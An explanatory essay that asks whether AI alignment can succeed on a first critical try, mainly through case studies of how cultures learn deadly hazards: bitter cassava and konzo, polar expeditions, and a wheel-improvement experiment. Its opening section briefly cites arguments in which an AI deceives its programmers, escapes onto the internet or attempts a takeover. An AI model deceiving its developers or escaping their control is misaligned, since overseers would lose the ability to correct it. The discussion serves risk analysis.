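# Can AI Alignment Succeed on the First Critical Try? Evidence from How Cultures Learn Deadly Hazards

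## What a first critical try is, and how cultures pass on knowledge of danger

In AI safety research, the "first critical try" means the first time people run an AI that could defeat humanity if it chose to. Nobody could correct a failure, so some researchers conclude that people must get such an AI right without having failed with one before. But people routinely learn to avoid deadly hazards without personal failure. Few of those who leave a death cap mushroom in the ground have seen anyone die of one. They avoid it because somebody warned them or because everyone around them avoids it too. How this learning works, and what its drawbacks are, bears on whether AI developers could do the same.

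### The claim about AI

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment has to work on the first critical try at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because an unaligned AI at that level would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. His examples of "dangerous" include an AI smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks.

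He set a low bar for success. He would have been satisfied with a powerful AI that carried out some huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought ordinary science would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that people who had a textbook from a century ahead could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work) in six months. He drew a comparison with machine learning, where most neural networks relied for decades on a fragile mathematical function, the sigmoid. Because a bad network killed no one, researchers had time to find and popularize max(x, 0), a far simpler function that worked much better.

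Yudkowsky also conceded, though summaries of his view often omit it, that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", whose failures will not kill everyone. With more powerful systems, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He doubted that the early information would be enough, because developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on that training once it is strong. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions of learning or testing and the conditions of use. Yudkowsky expected this shift to be large, with some problems, such as deliberate deception of the programmers, appearing only in more capable systems. Other alignment researchers dispute how much of the early learning would fail to carry over.

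Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, tied the idea to a more definite moment, when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage. An AI, or a set of AIs, has this advantage when it could disempower all humans if it tried. Once that happens, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. Earlier failures may be very bad but still survivable, meaning that they leave people alive and able to notice what happened, explain it and change what they do. One example would be an AI caught in a failed takeover attempt.

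### Learning from other people

Social learning is learning by watching, copying or listening to others rather than through one's own trials. It doesn't require great intelligence. Young rats being weaned, for example, seek out an adult that is feeding and eat whatever it eats. This example comes from *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2017), a critical review of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*.

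Human babies seem to be born ready to learn this kind of lesson about plants. The psychologists Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn gave infants aged 8 to 18 months unfamiliar plants to touch, such as basil and parsley, and manufactured objects, such as wooden spoons and small lamps. Many of the infants refused to touch the plants, and the rest hesitated much longer than they did with the objects, according to the extracts from Henrich's book in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019). The reasoning behind the experiment, according to *Protective Behavioral Strategies*, a project page of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, is that fatally toxic plants can look delicate and beautiful, so the safest policy is to avoid any unknown plant until somebody provides more information about it.

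Infants can learn that a plant is edible by watching an adult eat from it. In *Selective Social Learning of Plant Edibility in 6- and 18-Month-Old Infants*, Wertz and Wynn reported that babies who saw an adult put items from a plant and from an artefact into the mouth then treated the plant, but not the artefact, as a source of food. According to Henrich, the preference disappeared when the adult tucked the items behind an ear instead. *Can I Eat That Too?* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes how 18-month-olds also extend the lesson to similar-looking plants after watching an adult eat just once, though only about two-thirds of them chose the matching plant. None of these children were exposed to poison, so the experiments cannot show how many lives learning this way saves. They do show that children refuse plants by default and accept them after seeing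 someone else eat them, a rule they can follow without knowing what a toxin is.

Adults who lack such teachers, or ignore them, can do surprisingly badly. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain took an American party of 27 experienced frontiersmen across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the indigenous Cuna. According to Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023), they repeatedly poisoned themselves on local plants and animals, including a deadly toad, and six of them died of starvation or poisoning. A British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the others. The Cuna had been living well in the same forest for centuries at least.

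Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition ended worse. Ice trapped his ships off King William Island in 1846, and the entire crew died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik people had lived there for almost a millennium, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) treats such disasters as natural experiments on whether intelligence alone can keep people alive. It compares Franklin with the Norwegian Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island from 1903. Amundsen learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he survived with all his crew. The comparison is loose, because Franklin's crew numbered 129 and may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, whereas the Netsilik lived in small groups. Still, the British had two years, a good library and a strong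 reason to learn, and they did not work out the survival skills that a Netsilik child would have learned from relatives.

### How practices improve without anyone understanding them

The Netsilik built up their knowledge over generations, which anthropologists explain by a cycle somewhat like biological evolution. People vary how they do things, on purpose or by mistake. Some versions outlast others, either because the people who use them survive or because more people copy them. The next generation learns the surviving versions and varies them again.

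When the cycle keeps producing improvements, it creates cumulative culture, which is knowledge and practices improved over generations beyond what one person could work out alone. For example, the Arctic offered only driftwood, horn and antler, so Inuit bowyers arrived at a short, backward-curving bow with a web of woven sinew lashed to its back. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces the requirements to four: a new or changed behaviour, its spread by social learning, a gain in performance, and repetition of the whole sequence. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat boiled eggs, but this doesn't meet the last requirement because no later meerkat improves on the method. Researchers still disagree about how much of human behaviour the process explains, and some attribute more of it to individual reasoning.

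Boyd and colleagues recount an example of this cycle, the development of the West Greenland kayak keel. Inuit hunters could not use guns from their kayaks because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which had no effect. He then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but their versions were poorly made, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. That placement turned out to be the decisive feature that made the plates work, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into the modern keel.

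The young hunters may well have followed Reimer because of his standing. Prestige-biased copying means imitating people whom others respect, often copying more than the skill that earned them that respect. An admirer of a basketball star cannot tell whether the star's success comes from practice or from eating carrots, so may copy both. Conformist copying means following the majority. For example, a newcomer who sees nearly every household throw away a certain berry throws it away too. People can copy in either way without knowing why a practice works.

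Clarke and Heyes point to a gap in the theory, which does not explain why people who cannot tell good designs from bad would copy the good ones more often. One answer they sketch is that the biases happen to favor good designs. If older people tend to use better tools, then copying older people spreads better tools. The link between age and good choices is stronger for deadly hazards than for tools, because a woman who has reached seventy on her diet has shown that it does not kill quickly. Her age is much weaker evidence about a food that kills rarely, and copying her offers no protection from a danger that has not occurred in her lifetime.

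A practice can also work when its users do not know why, which is called causal opacity. Traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in maize dishes. The ash is alkaline and frees the vitamin niacin in the grain, which prevents the deficiency disease pellagra. Henrich reports that when researchers asked about the ash, people called it their "custom" and thought it unnecessary. Many outsiders who adopted maize without the alkaline treatment developed pellagra. Alexander's review gives official figures of three million American cases and up to 100,000 deaths before scientists identified the missing vitamin in the 1930s. The long processing of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, is another example of causal opacity.

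A practice lasts only as long as people pass it on. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. According to Boyd and colleagues, the survivors remembered the kayak, the fishing spear and the bow but could not make them, and they went without for about 40 years, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the skills back. The trust that preserves good practices also preserves bad ones, as long as the harm is not obvious to the people who follow them.

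### Who paid for the list

Suppose a valley has 50 kinds of plant that look edible, and 5 of them are lethal. A newcomer who knows nothing about them tastes 10 different kinds at random. The first is safe with probability 45/50, the second with probability 44/49, and so on down to 36/41 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the newcomer about a 31% chance of surviving. The people who live there give a second newcomer a list of the five lethal plants. She avoids all five and survives her first day, without knowing any chemistry or having earlier mistakes to learn from.

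For her, this is success on the first try, but someone had to find out which five plants belonged on the list. If 50 people each taste one kind while the others watch, 5 die and the 45 survivors know every lethal plant in the valley. Of the next thousand newcomers, about 690 would have died tasting at random, but with the list none need die. One person could never have compiled the list alone, because the first lethal plant would have killed them and their findings would have been lost.

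The number of deaths need not be exactly five. Some poisons sicken at a small dose before they kill at a large one, and a single bout of sickness is often enough to put an animal off a food for good. *The Development of Feeding Competence in Rehabilitant Orphaned Orangutans* (2023) lists this one-trial aversion and copying a companion's choice of food among the safeguards that keep inexperienced animals from potentially lethal mistakes. A slow poison raises the number of deaths, since the survivors may blame the wrong plant and keep eating the poisonous one. If the list omits just one of the five deadly kinds, a newcomer who trusts it and eats 10 of the 46 supposedly safe kinds has about a 22% chance of dying.

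Later users of the list add nothing to it, and Boyd and colleagues show that this can cancel the benefit of copying altogether. In a simplified version of their argument, the right behaviour is worth *b*, and having to find it alone reduces that by *c*, so a person who learns alone ends up with *b* − *c*. A copier avoids this loss but has only a probability *q* of picking up behaviour that still suits local conditions, so copying is worth *qb* on average. While copiers are few, *q* is high and copying works better than learning alone, so more people copy. Soon people are copying other copiers, the original discovery dates from ever older conditions, and *q* falls until *qb* equals *b* − *c*. Everybody then does exactly as well as if nobody copied. A population gains from copying only if copying also helps it produce new knowledge, for example when people test things for themselves where testing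 is easy and copy where it is hard, or when they add small improvements to what they inherit. Some people must therefore keep checking the plant list, especially after the group moves to another valley, where the old list may be wrong.

A person's first try, then, is seldom the group's first try. Carlsmith gives the example of a bottle of water, where the first sip is a critical try with respect to deadly poison, and one from which "I, at least" could not learn. Other people could learn from it, because they would find the body and the bottle and avoid the rest of the batch. Groups build up knowledge of deadly things through failures like this, which kill one person but which others survive.

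"Seldom" allows for exceptions, such as the first band to enter a new country, which had no inherited knowledge of its plants. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. For the first band to arrive, the first meal was a first try as a group. If the band had eaten poisonous plants and died out, other bands elsewhere would have survived, and one of them might have come the same way later. Yudkowsky's claim concerns a try by the whole species, with no other band left to come after it. Any knowledge of the danger that people have at that point must come from failures they have already survived or from reasoning about a failure that nobody has yet seen.

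## Bitter cassava: making a poisonous root safe

People whose main food is a poisonous plant have to learn a procedure for making it safe, while a list of poisonous plants is enough for people who can avoid them. Cassava, also called manioc, is a tropical shrub with large starchy roots that farmers domesticated about 10,000 years ago at the southern edge of the Amazon basin. It tolerates drought and grows in soil too poor for most crops, but the roots of its "bitter" varieties contain enough cyanide to sicken or kill people who eat them unprepared. The Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon, mostly plant bitter varieties, although they could plant milder ones. The bitter varieties yield more in their gardens, probably because insects and diseases damage them less.

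Their health then depends on processing every batch of roots for several days. Researchers disagree about why people keep doing all of it, and the answer bears on how far an inherited practice can protect people who do not know its purpose.

### How the root poisons people

An intact root holds very little free cyanide. Its cells store the compound linamarin, and an enzyme that breaks linamarin down is kept separate in the cell walls. When an animal bites the root or a cook grates it, the cells break and the two mix. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) describes how the enzyme then turns linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, an unstable substance that decomposes into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. Warmth speeds up the decomposition and acid slows it down. Hydrogen cyanide evaporates easily, so a cook can remove much of the poison by breaking up the root and waiting.

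Cooking a whole root is a poor way to remove cyanide, probably because heat disables the enzyme before it can break down the linamarin. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European food safety review, boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half the cyanide. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* gives a typical cyanide range of 100 to 500 milligrams per kilogram for fresh bitter roots in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Health Organization's safe limit for flour is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

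A large dose causes acute poisoning, generally four to six hours after the meal, with dizziness, headache, vomiting and sometimes convulsions. People can connect an illness like this with what they ate. After a funeral in western Uganda in September 2017, a hospital admitted 33 people with vomiting, diarrhoea and stomach pains, and within three days of the funeral local officials had notified the health ministry of suspected food poisoning. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* (Alitubeera, Eyu and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigators traced the outbreak to a cassava dish and then to flour from a single wholesaler.

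The harm from smaller doses of cyanide over a long period is harder to trace to cassava. The liver turns cyanide into thiocyanate, a far less toxic substance that leaves the body in urine. This takes sulphur, which people get from protein, and cassava roots contain little protein. Someone who eats almost nothing else therefore takes in more cyanide and has less sulphur to convert it. Thiocyanate also reduces the iodine available to the thyroid. *When plants bite back* explains that this can worsen goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, in people who are short of iodine.

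Konzo is a permanent paralysis of the legs that follows several weeks of eating badly processed cassava and little protein. It comes on abruptly, sometimes during a long walk, and then neither worsens nor heals. Some patients can walk with sticks, and others cannot walk at all. Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 reported cases in Africa up to 2009, and cite an unofficial figure of 100,000 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000. Scientists have not settled how cassava damages the nerves, and they know of no other source of cyanide that causes the same injury. In the Congo, "konzo" was the name of a fetish that hunters used with their traps to weaken animals' legs, and villagers attributed the paralysis to sorcery or divine punishment after somebody had misused it.

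### The Tukanoan procedure

The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* includes extracts from Henrich's book that describe the Tukanoan method. Women scrape the roots, grate them to a pulp, and wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil and drink the liquid, but leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days before baking them into bread. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

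The chemistry suggests what each step does. Grating breaks the cells and starts the reaction. *Cassava root* (Fertilizer Daily, 2024) reports that traditional Amazonian graters, boards set with fish teeth or rough tin, do this thoroughly. Washing carries away linamarin and its breakdown products, and boiling the wash water drives off the cyanide. The linamarin left in the starch and fibre has time to break down during the two days of standing, and baking removes more of the cyanide gas.

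The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide left in the food at each stage. According to the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, it fell every time until only a negligible amount remained. Some steps can remove much more than others, as in the making of Brazilian cassava flour. *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports 160 milligrams per kilogram in the fresh root, 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding alone removed about 7% of the cyanide, and a cook who stopped after pressing would have food with nearly seven times the safe limit. Brazilian producers press and roast the pulp instead of letting starch stand for two days, so these figures cannot show how much cyanide the Tukanoan wait removes.

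### Copying on trust, or a taste for sour bread

Henrich considers what a Tukanoan girl could learn about the procedure on her own. She has rarely, if ever, seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the procedure works. Even if it worked badly and many of her neighbours had goitres, she would have trouble connecting their swollen necks with a food everybody had eaten for years without apparent harm.

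Henrich then imagines a self-reliant mother who tries to improve on the method she was taught. She decides that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and finds that the taste still goes when she skips some of the tedious steps. Henrich says that boiling is enough to remove or reduce the bitterness and prevent the stomach trouble, but does not prevent chronic poisoning from bitter varieties. The mother now has more time for her children, but years or decades later her family begins to fall ill. Her reasoning was sensible and her experiment seemed to succeed, yet she would have done better to copy every step. Henrich concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often put more "faith" in what their culture hands down than in their own intuitions and experience.

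Mercier and Morin agree that a single person would have struggled to invent the procedure and that the Tukanoans do not know the chemistry, but they disagree that blind copying keeps the procedure going. The early steps take most of the labour, and any cook can notice that they make the food less bitter and stop it from causing violent sickness. Only the wait needs another explanation, and waiting takes hardly any effort.

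They emailed Dufour to ask whether the delay changed the taste. She replied that it improves fermentation, which gives the bread "a more sourdough taste" and a more bread-like texture. People preferred both and often remarked on how well a particular woman made bread. If a cook skipped the wait, her family would complain the same week, long before any of them developed a goitre.

This reply weakens Henrich's example without refuting him. Dufour specified that the preference for the sour taste was cultural, so generations of Tukanoans might have let the dough stand because everyone else did, then come to like the result. Mercier and Morin acknowledge this and propose having people from various cultures taste bread made from cassava that had stood for a few days and bread made from cassava that had not. If people who had never eaten either preferred the first kind, Tukanoan cooks would not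 need faith in tradition to keep waiting. If only people who had grown up with it preferred it, Tukanoans might have copied the practice first and acquired the taste later.

Even then, the test would not show why Tukanoan women wait today, because an acquired taste could make them wait just as an inborn one could. Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving the cooks a starter that made the dough sour and bread-like overnight. Women who waited for the flavour would presumably stop waiting, while those who waited because their mothers did would continue. The researchers would have to check that the bread was safe before anyone ate it. If taste sustains the practice, the practice protects people only as long as the flavour takes about as long to develop as the poison takes to disappear.

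It is also unclear how much illness the final wait prevents. The mother in Henrich's argument is hypothetical. He points out that societies in the Americas have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years without evidence of chronic poisoning, but their processing may not be the only reason. ECHO, a nonprofit that advises small farmers, notes that Amazonian diets include a lot of fish, which supplies the sulphur needed to neutralize cyanide. A commenter on Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019) suggests that Amazonian peoples may have evolved a greater tolerance, but calls this purely conjectural.

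A long procedure may also include steps that remove no poison. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* (2021) measured cyanide in bitter roots during a traditional procedure in eastern Congo that takes 10 to 14 days. Cyanide fell to the safe level on the fourth day and was undetectable by the sixth. The study tested only one or two roots of each variety, but its figures suggest that a cook could have shortened the procedure by several days without harm. Cassava has become a standard example of blind copying, but a laboratory experiment with a wheel more directly tests the wider claim that techniques can improve without understanding.

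### The Mozambique outbreak of 1981

According to Fertilizer Daily, cassava began spreading to Africa and Asia in the 1500s. African cooks make the roots safe by methods that include soaking them, drying them in the sun, fermenting them in heaps, and grating and roasting them. Between 1965 and 2000, African production rose from 35 million to 90 million tons, partly because soils were losing fertility and fertilizer was getting more expensive. Poisoning outbreaks are a particular danger where the crop is new, but in the best-documented outbreaks of konzo, people already had a method that worked.

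In August 1981 Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor in charge of health care in a district of northern Mozambique, received an urgent report from a rural health post. About 30 women and children with paralysed legs had arrived there in the previous few days. He went at once and found around 40. The region was suffering its worst drought in living memory. Rosling's *Nutritionsepidemiologi* (1988) describes how his team looked for other cases. Elected village leaders listed everyone with a recent paralysis, and nurses, after a day's training, went round by motorcycle to examine them. In five weeks they screened an area with about 500,000 inhabitants. The eventual total was 1,102 cases, mostly women and children. The search missed others, many of them girls whose families hesitated to show them to male nurses. None of the local leaders had heard of the disease.

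The doctors first had to find out whether the disease was infectious. Blood and spinal fluid showed no sign of infection. The port of Nacala, with 85,000 people, had no cases, although it was only 30 kilometres away and people travelled between the two areas daily. The coastal population, who lived by fishing, trade and wages, also escaped the disease.

When asked formally about their diet, people were ashamed of how little they had and described the meals they would have liked to eat. The team learned more from repeated conversations with small groups. Families normally dried their cassava in the sun throughout August and September. In 1981 the maize and beans failed, and by June there was no food left. People kept the cassava in the ground as long as they could, hoping for rain, then dug it up in July and August and ate it without drying it. Most families had felt the typical symptoms of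 cyanide poisoning a few hours after a meal, but the paralysis did not come directly after these attacks.

Rosling thought the strongest evidence against the cassava was the timing of the paralyses and the high levels of thiocyanate in the patients' blood. The paralyses began between July and September, when people were eating undried roots. Hunger grew worse afterwards, but the outbreak stopped, so starvation alone cannot have caused it. When the team compared 17 patients with 17 neighbours of the same sex and age, the neighbours had almost as much thiocyanate in their blood, but the patients' households had eaten significantly less fish and meat. Almost everyone seems to have been exposed to the poison, and a lack of protein probably helped to determine who was paralysed. Investigators of a 1985 outbreak in Tanzania, who did not know about the Mozambican work, also blamed badly processed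 cassava eaten during a drought.

In a different version of the story, from Rosling's later book *Factfulness*, farmers sold their processed cassava at record prices and came home so hungry that they ate raw roots from the fields. The 1988 article, written much closer to the events, does not mention these sales. A reader quoted the *Factfulness* version beneath Mercier and Morin's essay, and Mercier replied that quick symptoms would have taught people why they should not eat raw cassava. The article supports him on that point. Most families had felt the poison's effects, but they ate the roots anyway because they had nothing else.

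In Kenya in 2011, after three years of drought, two poor families ate cassava even though it tasted bitter, and each lost a young child, according to a report from the Australian National University. In Mozambique, war led people to shorten the usual one to three weeks of drying to a day or less, according to ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique*. They had turned to bitter varieties partly because monkeys and wild pigs left them alone. *Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* (2011) gives a total of over 600 cases of konzo for 1992 and 1993.

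### Shortened soaking in Zaire

People also cut the procedure short to earn money. In the Bandundu region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, women used to soak bitter roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway connected the region to the capital, Kinshasa, and traders came with lorries to buy cassava. They asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because well-soaked pieces broke up on the journey. Women began soaking the roots for even less time to sell more while prices were good. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, link this change to konzo. In the worst-hit village Rosling visited in 1987, 50 of the 248 inhabitants had developed the disease since 1976.

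Banea and colleagues interviewed 50 women in the affected region in 1989. When asked about roots they meant to sell, 42 said they soaked them for two nights and 8 said one. Nearly all said they soaked their own family's food for three. In group discussions, however, the women said that during the dry season most families often ate the roots meant for sale. They knew these roots could make them ill within hours. Health workers and local authorities had also told them about the suspected link with konzo, but short soaking continued and became a taboo subject. An earlier study had found no link between konzo and badly processed cassava, possibly because people would not talk about short soaking.

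The neighbouring region of Bas-Zaire had been selling cassava to Kinshasa for decades without any reported outbreak. All 20 women interviewed there soaked their roots for at least four nights, and almost all used a minimum number of nights to decide when the roots were ready. None of the women in Bandundu mentioned a minimum, and they instead looked for signs such as floating roots, bubbles or softness.

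Bas-Zaire had advantages besides the four-night rule that may have helped keep it safe. It was less poor than Bandundu, and its cassava sold for a higher price. Its main dish, *chikwangue*, is a steamed paste that cooks can make only from soft, well-soaked roots, so a woman who took the roots out too early could not make it. People in Bandundu ate a stiff porridge made from flour, and they could dry and pound even hard roots into flour. The study covered too few places to show which of these differences mattered most.

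Shortcuts do not explain every outbreak. A survey of the Kahemba zone, also in Congo, found 237 people with konzo, 101 of whom had developed it in 1996. But according to *Konzo outbreak, in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996* (2002), people in all the villages processed cassava the same way, and the method had not changed. The survey could not fully explain the increase. Nzwalo and Cliff mention one way an unchanged method can fail. A lack of water raises the amount of linamarin in the plant, sometimes so far that the usual processing leaves too much behind. This would be a distribution shift, because people developed the method on less poisonous roots.

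### What a cook can notice, and what she cannot

Bitterness helps people learn because it decreases as they remove most of the cyanide. Within a few days, a cook can try two methods, taste the results and keep the better one. Sickness a few hours after dinner is a more dangerous signal but still a fairly clear one. Hard roots may be the best warning, because they ruin chikwangue and the cook stops before anyone eats.

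People can learn much less from konzo, even where it is common. In one Mozambican village in 1981, 34 in every 1,000 people developed it, according to figures in *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region*. If cases had occurred at random, a family of six would have had about an 81% chance of having none. Cases actually cluster in families, so even more households would have eaten the same food without seeing paralysis at home. Milder damage is even harder to notice. Two years after epidemics, doctors found abnormal ankle reflexes in many schoolchildren who seemed healthy.

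Nardoo, an Australian fern, may have harmed people without a bad taste to warn them. The explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north, then ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek on the way back in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and nardoo cakes, which were made from the fern's spore cases. The explorers later gathered and ground their own nardoo. Wills wrote in his diary that it satisfied his appetite, although he was becoming too weak to move. Both men died. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him.

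In 1994 the biochemists Earl and McCleary proposed that thiaminase, an enzyme in nardoo, had destroyed the vitamin B1 in the explorers' food and given them beriberi, a deficiency disease that causes weakness and nerve damage. The plant does contain the enzyme, and it has poisoned sheep. The diagnosis of the two men is less certain, because nobody tested them for the deficiency and they were also starving, exhausted and probably short of other vitamins. Henrich includes nardoo with cassava among the foods that people must prepare by faithfully copying every step. It is plausible that the explorers died because they left out a step, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence connecting konzo with badly processed cassava.

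People who know a rule but not the reason for it also cannot tell which part is least dangerous to leave out when they cannot follow it in full. Banea and colleagues demonstrated this in 1990 by asking two women in an affected village to process very bitter roots by three common shortcuts. The women made either large dried pieces, called *cossettes*, or small pounded ones, called *miettes*, then ground them into flour. The table gives averages for 15 samples of each.

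| Product | Nights of soaking | Moisture in the flour | Cyanide left (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cossettes | 1 | 41% | 115 |
| Miettes | 1 | 44% | 26 |
| Miettes | 2 | 17% | 185 |

The miettes soaked for two nights contained about seven times as much cyanide as those soaked for one. Pounding wet roots speeds up the breakdown of linamarin, but the reaction almost stops once the pulp gets too dry. After two nights the roots were soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the water, so the pieces dried quickly in the sun and the linamarin stayed in them. After one night the roots were still elastic and held more water, which gave the reaction more time. A cook who judged by soaking time, or by how dry and easily pounded the flour was, would have chosen the most poisonous of the three.

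Knowing the chemistry also let researchers add a step called the "wetting method", in which a cook dampens the flour and lets it stand before cooking so that the remaining linamarin can break down. In villages in the Boko area of Congo, this reduced average cyanide levels from 19–41 milligrams per kilogram to 8–12. For Bandundu, Banea and colleagues thought the best advice might be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods." They expected prevention to be more complicated in places where bitter cassava was new and families had no inherited method for processing it.

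## The wheel experiment: improving a device without understanding it

Nobody recorded how the Tukanoan cassava procedure developed, so we can only guess how much its inventors understood. In a laboratory, researchers can watch a technique improve and test what each person knows along the way. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi did this in an experiment in Lille, France, published in 2019.

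The wheel experiment tested two explanations of how people came to have tools as good as bows and kayaks. According to the "cognitive niche" hypothesis, people can invent and improve such tools because they reason unusually well about cause and effect. The "cultural niche" hypothesis, which Boyd and Henrich helped develop, attributes them to cumulative culture, which requires much less understanding.

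### Five students and a wheel

The device was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke had a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. A student chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter set the real wheel to match and released it, and the screen showed its speed. Each student had five tries.

The wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia, which is how strongly it resists being spun, and on the position of its centre of mass, or balance point. The moment of inertia is lower when the weights are close to the axle. If the balance point starts above the axle and towards the downhill side, it falls as the wheel begins to turn and speeds the wheel up. Moving weights outward to shift the balance point also increases the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheels were a compromise between the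 two. One good arrangement had the top weight far out and the other three close in.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. They never met, but everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Their pay depended partly on how well the next student's first wheels did, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements. After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in balance point. Someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

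On their last try, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the metre. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, so measured understanding did not improve.

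### Passing on a theory

Derex and colleagues ran another 14 chains in which students could also leave a written theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels got faster at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed along the chains, though it ended slightly higher than in the chains without theories.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 6 received one that covered both properties, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the balance point, and 18 received an irrelevant one.

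The half-true theories changed what people tried. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test questions about inertia but worse on those about the balance point. Students with a theory about the balance point showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because each group had seen only part of what the wheel could do. Among students who inherited no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge of the balance point.

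The wheel had only two properties to learn about, so what participants gained in understanding one roughly cancelled what they lost in understanding the other. Derex and colleagues warned that gains and losses are unlikely to balance in a technology with many properties, because knowing more about one would not make up for neglecting all the rest. Henrich's imagined mother, who thinks cassava processing is only for removing bitterness, has a half-true theory that neglects other properties in this way.

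### How far the wheel resembles a real technique

The five members of each chain had only 25 tries between them, enough to test about 0.1% of the possible arrangements. But the search was still fairly easy, because moving one weight by one position usually changes the speed only a little, so someone with a decent wheel can reach a better one in small steps. Derex and colleagues saw the wheel's simplicity as a strength, because people who cannot understand a device with two relevant properties are unlikely to understand a bow, which has many. This is a good argument about understanding, but it leaves open whether people could improve a much more complicated device in the same way. Cassava processing suggests they might not, because dried pieces in Bandundu contained far more cyanide after two nights of soaking than after one.

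The students tended to put the balance point at the axle or in the useful upper quarter of the wheel, so they had some sense of what would work even though many did badly on the test. Derex and colleagues acknowledged that this sense sped up the improvement, and could not tell whether it came from schooling, experience with similar objects or something inborn.

The feedback in the experiment was also unusually quick and harmless. A student knew the result in about half a minute, and the worst result was a wheel that stayed still or rolled backwards, which cost a little money. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, reran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and compared it with the Lille version and another from Lyon. In all three, speed usually dipped slightly on the first try after a handover.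 Högberg and colleagues think the newcomers began by trying their own ideas instead of using what they had inherited. This did no harm with a wheel, but someone who does the same with a poisonous root may die on the first try.

They also doubted that the task resembled how people learn to make real tools. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and many did not at first notice the wheel in front of them. The participants were literate students and university staff who spent about half an hour on the task, whereas a hunter handles bows from childhood and depends on them for food.

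### Was the test of understanding fair?

The Lyon version began with doubts about the Lille test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the Lyon researchers, points out that "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who expected the three answers to be right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost those marks. The Lyon team built their own wheel, wrote new tests without this option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased along the chains as the wheels got faster.

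The answer option probably doesn't fully explain the flat scores in Lille. It would have lowered students' scores at every position in the chain, so a real improvement should still have been visible, though smaller. Both teams also found what they had expected. Boyd had helped develop the theory that the Lille results supported, and the Lyon researchers were already writing an article on the importance of technical reasoning when they read about the Lille experiment.

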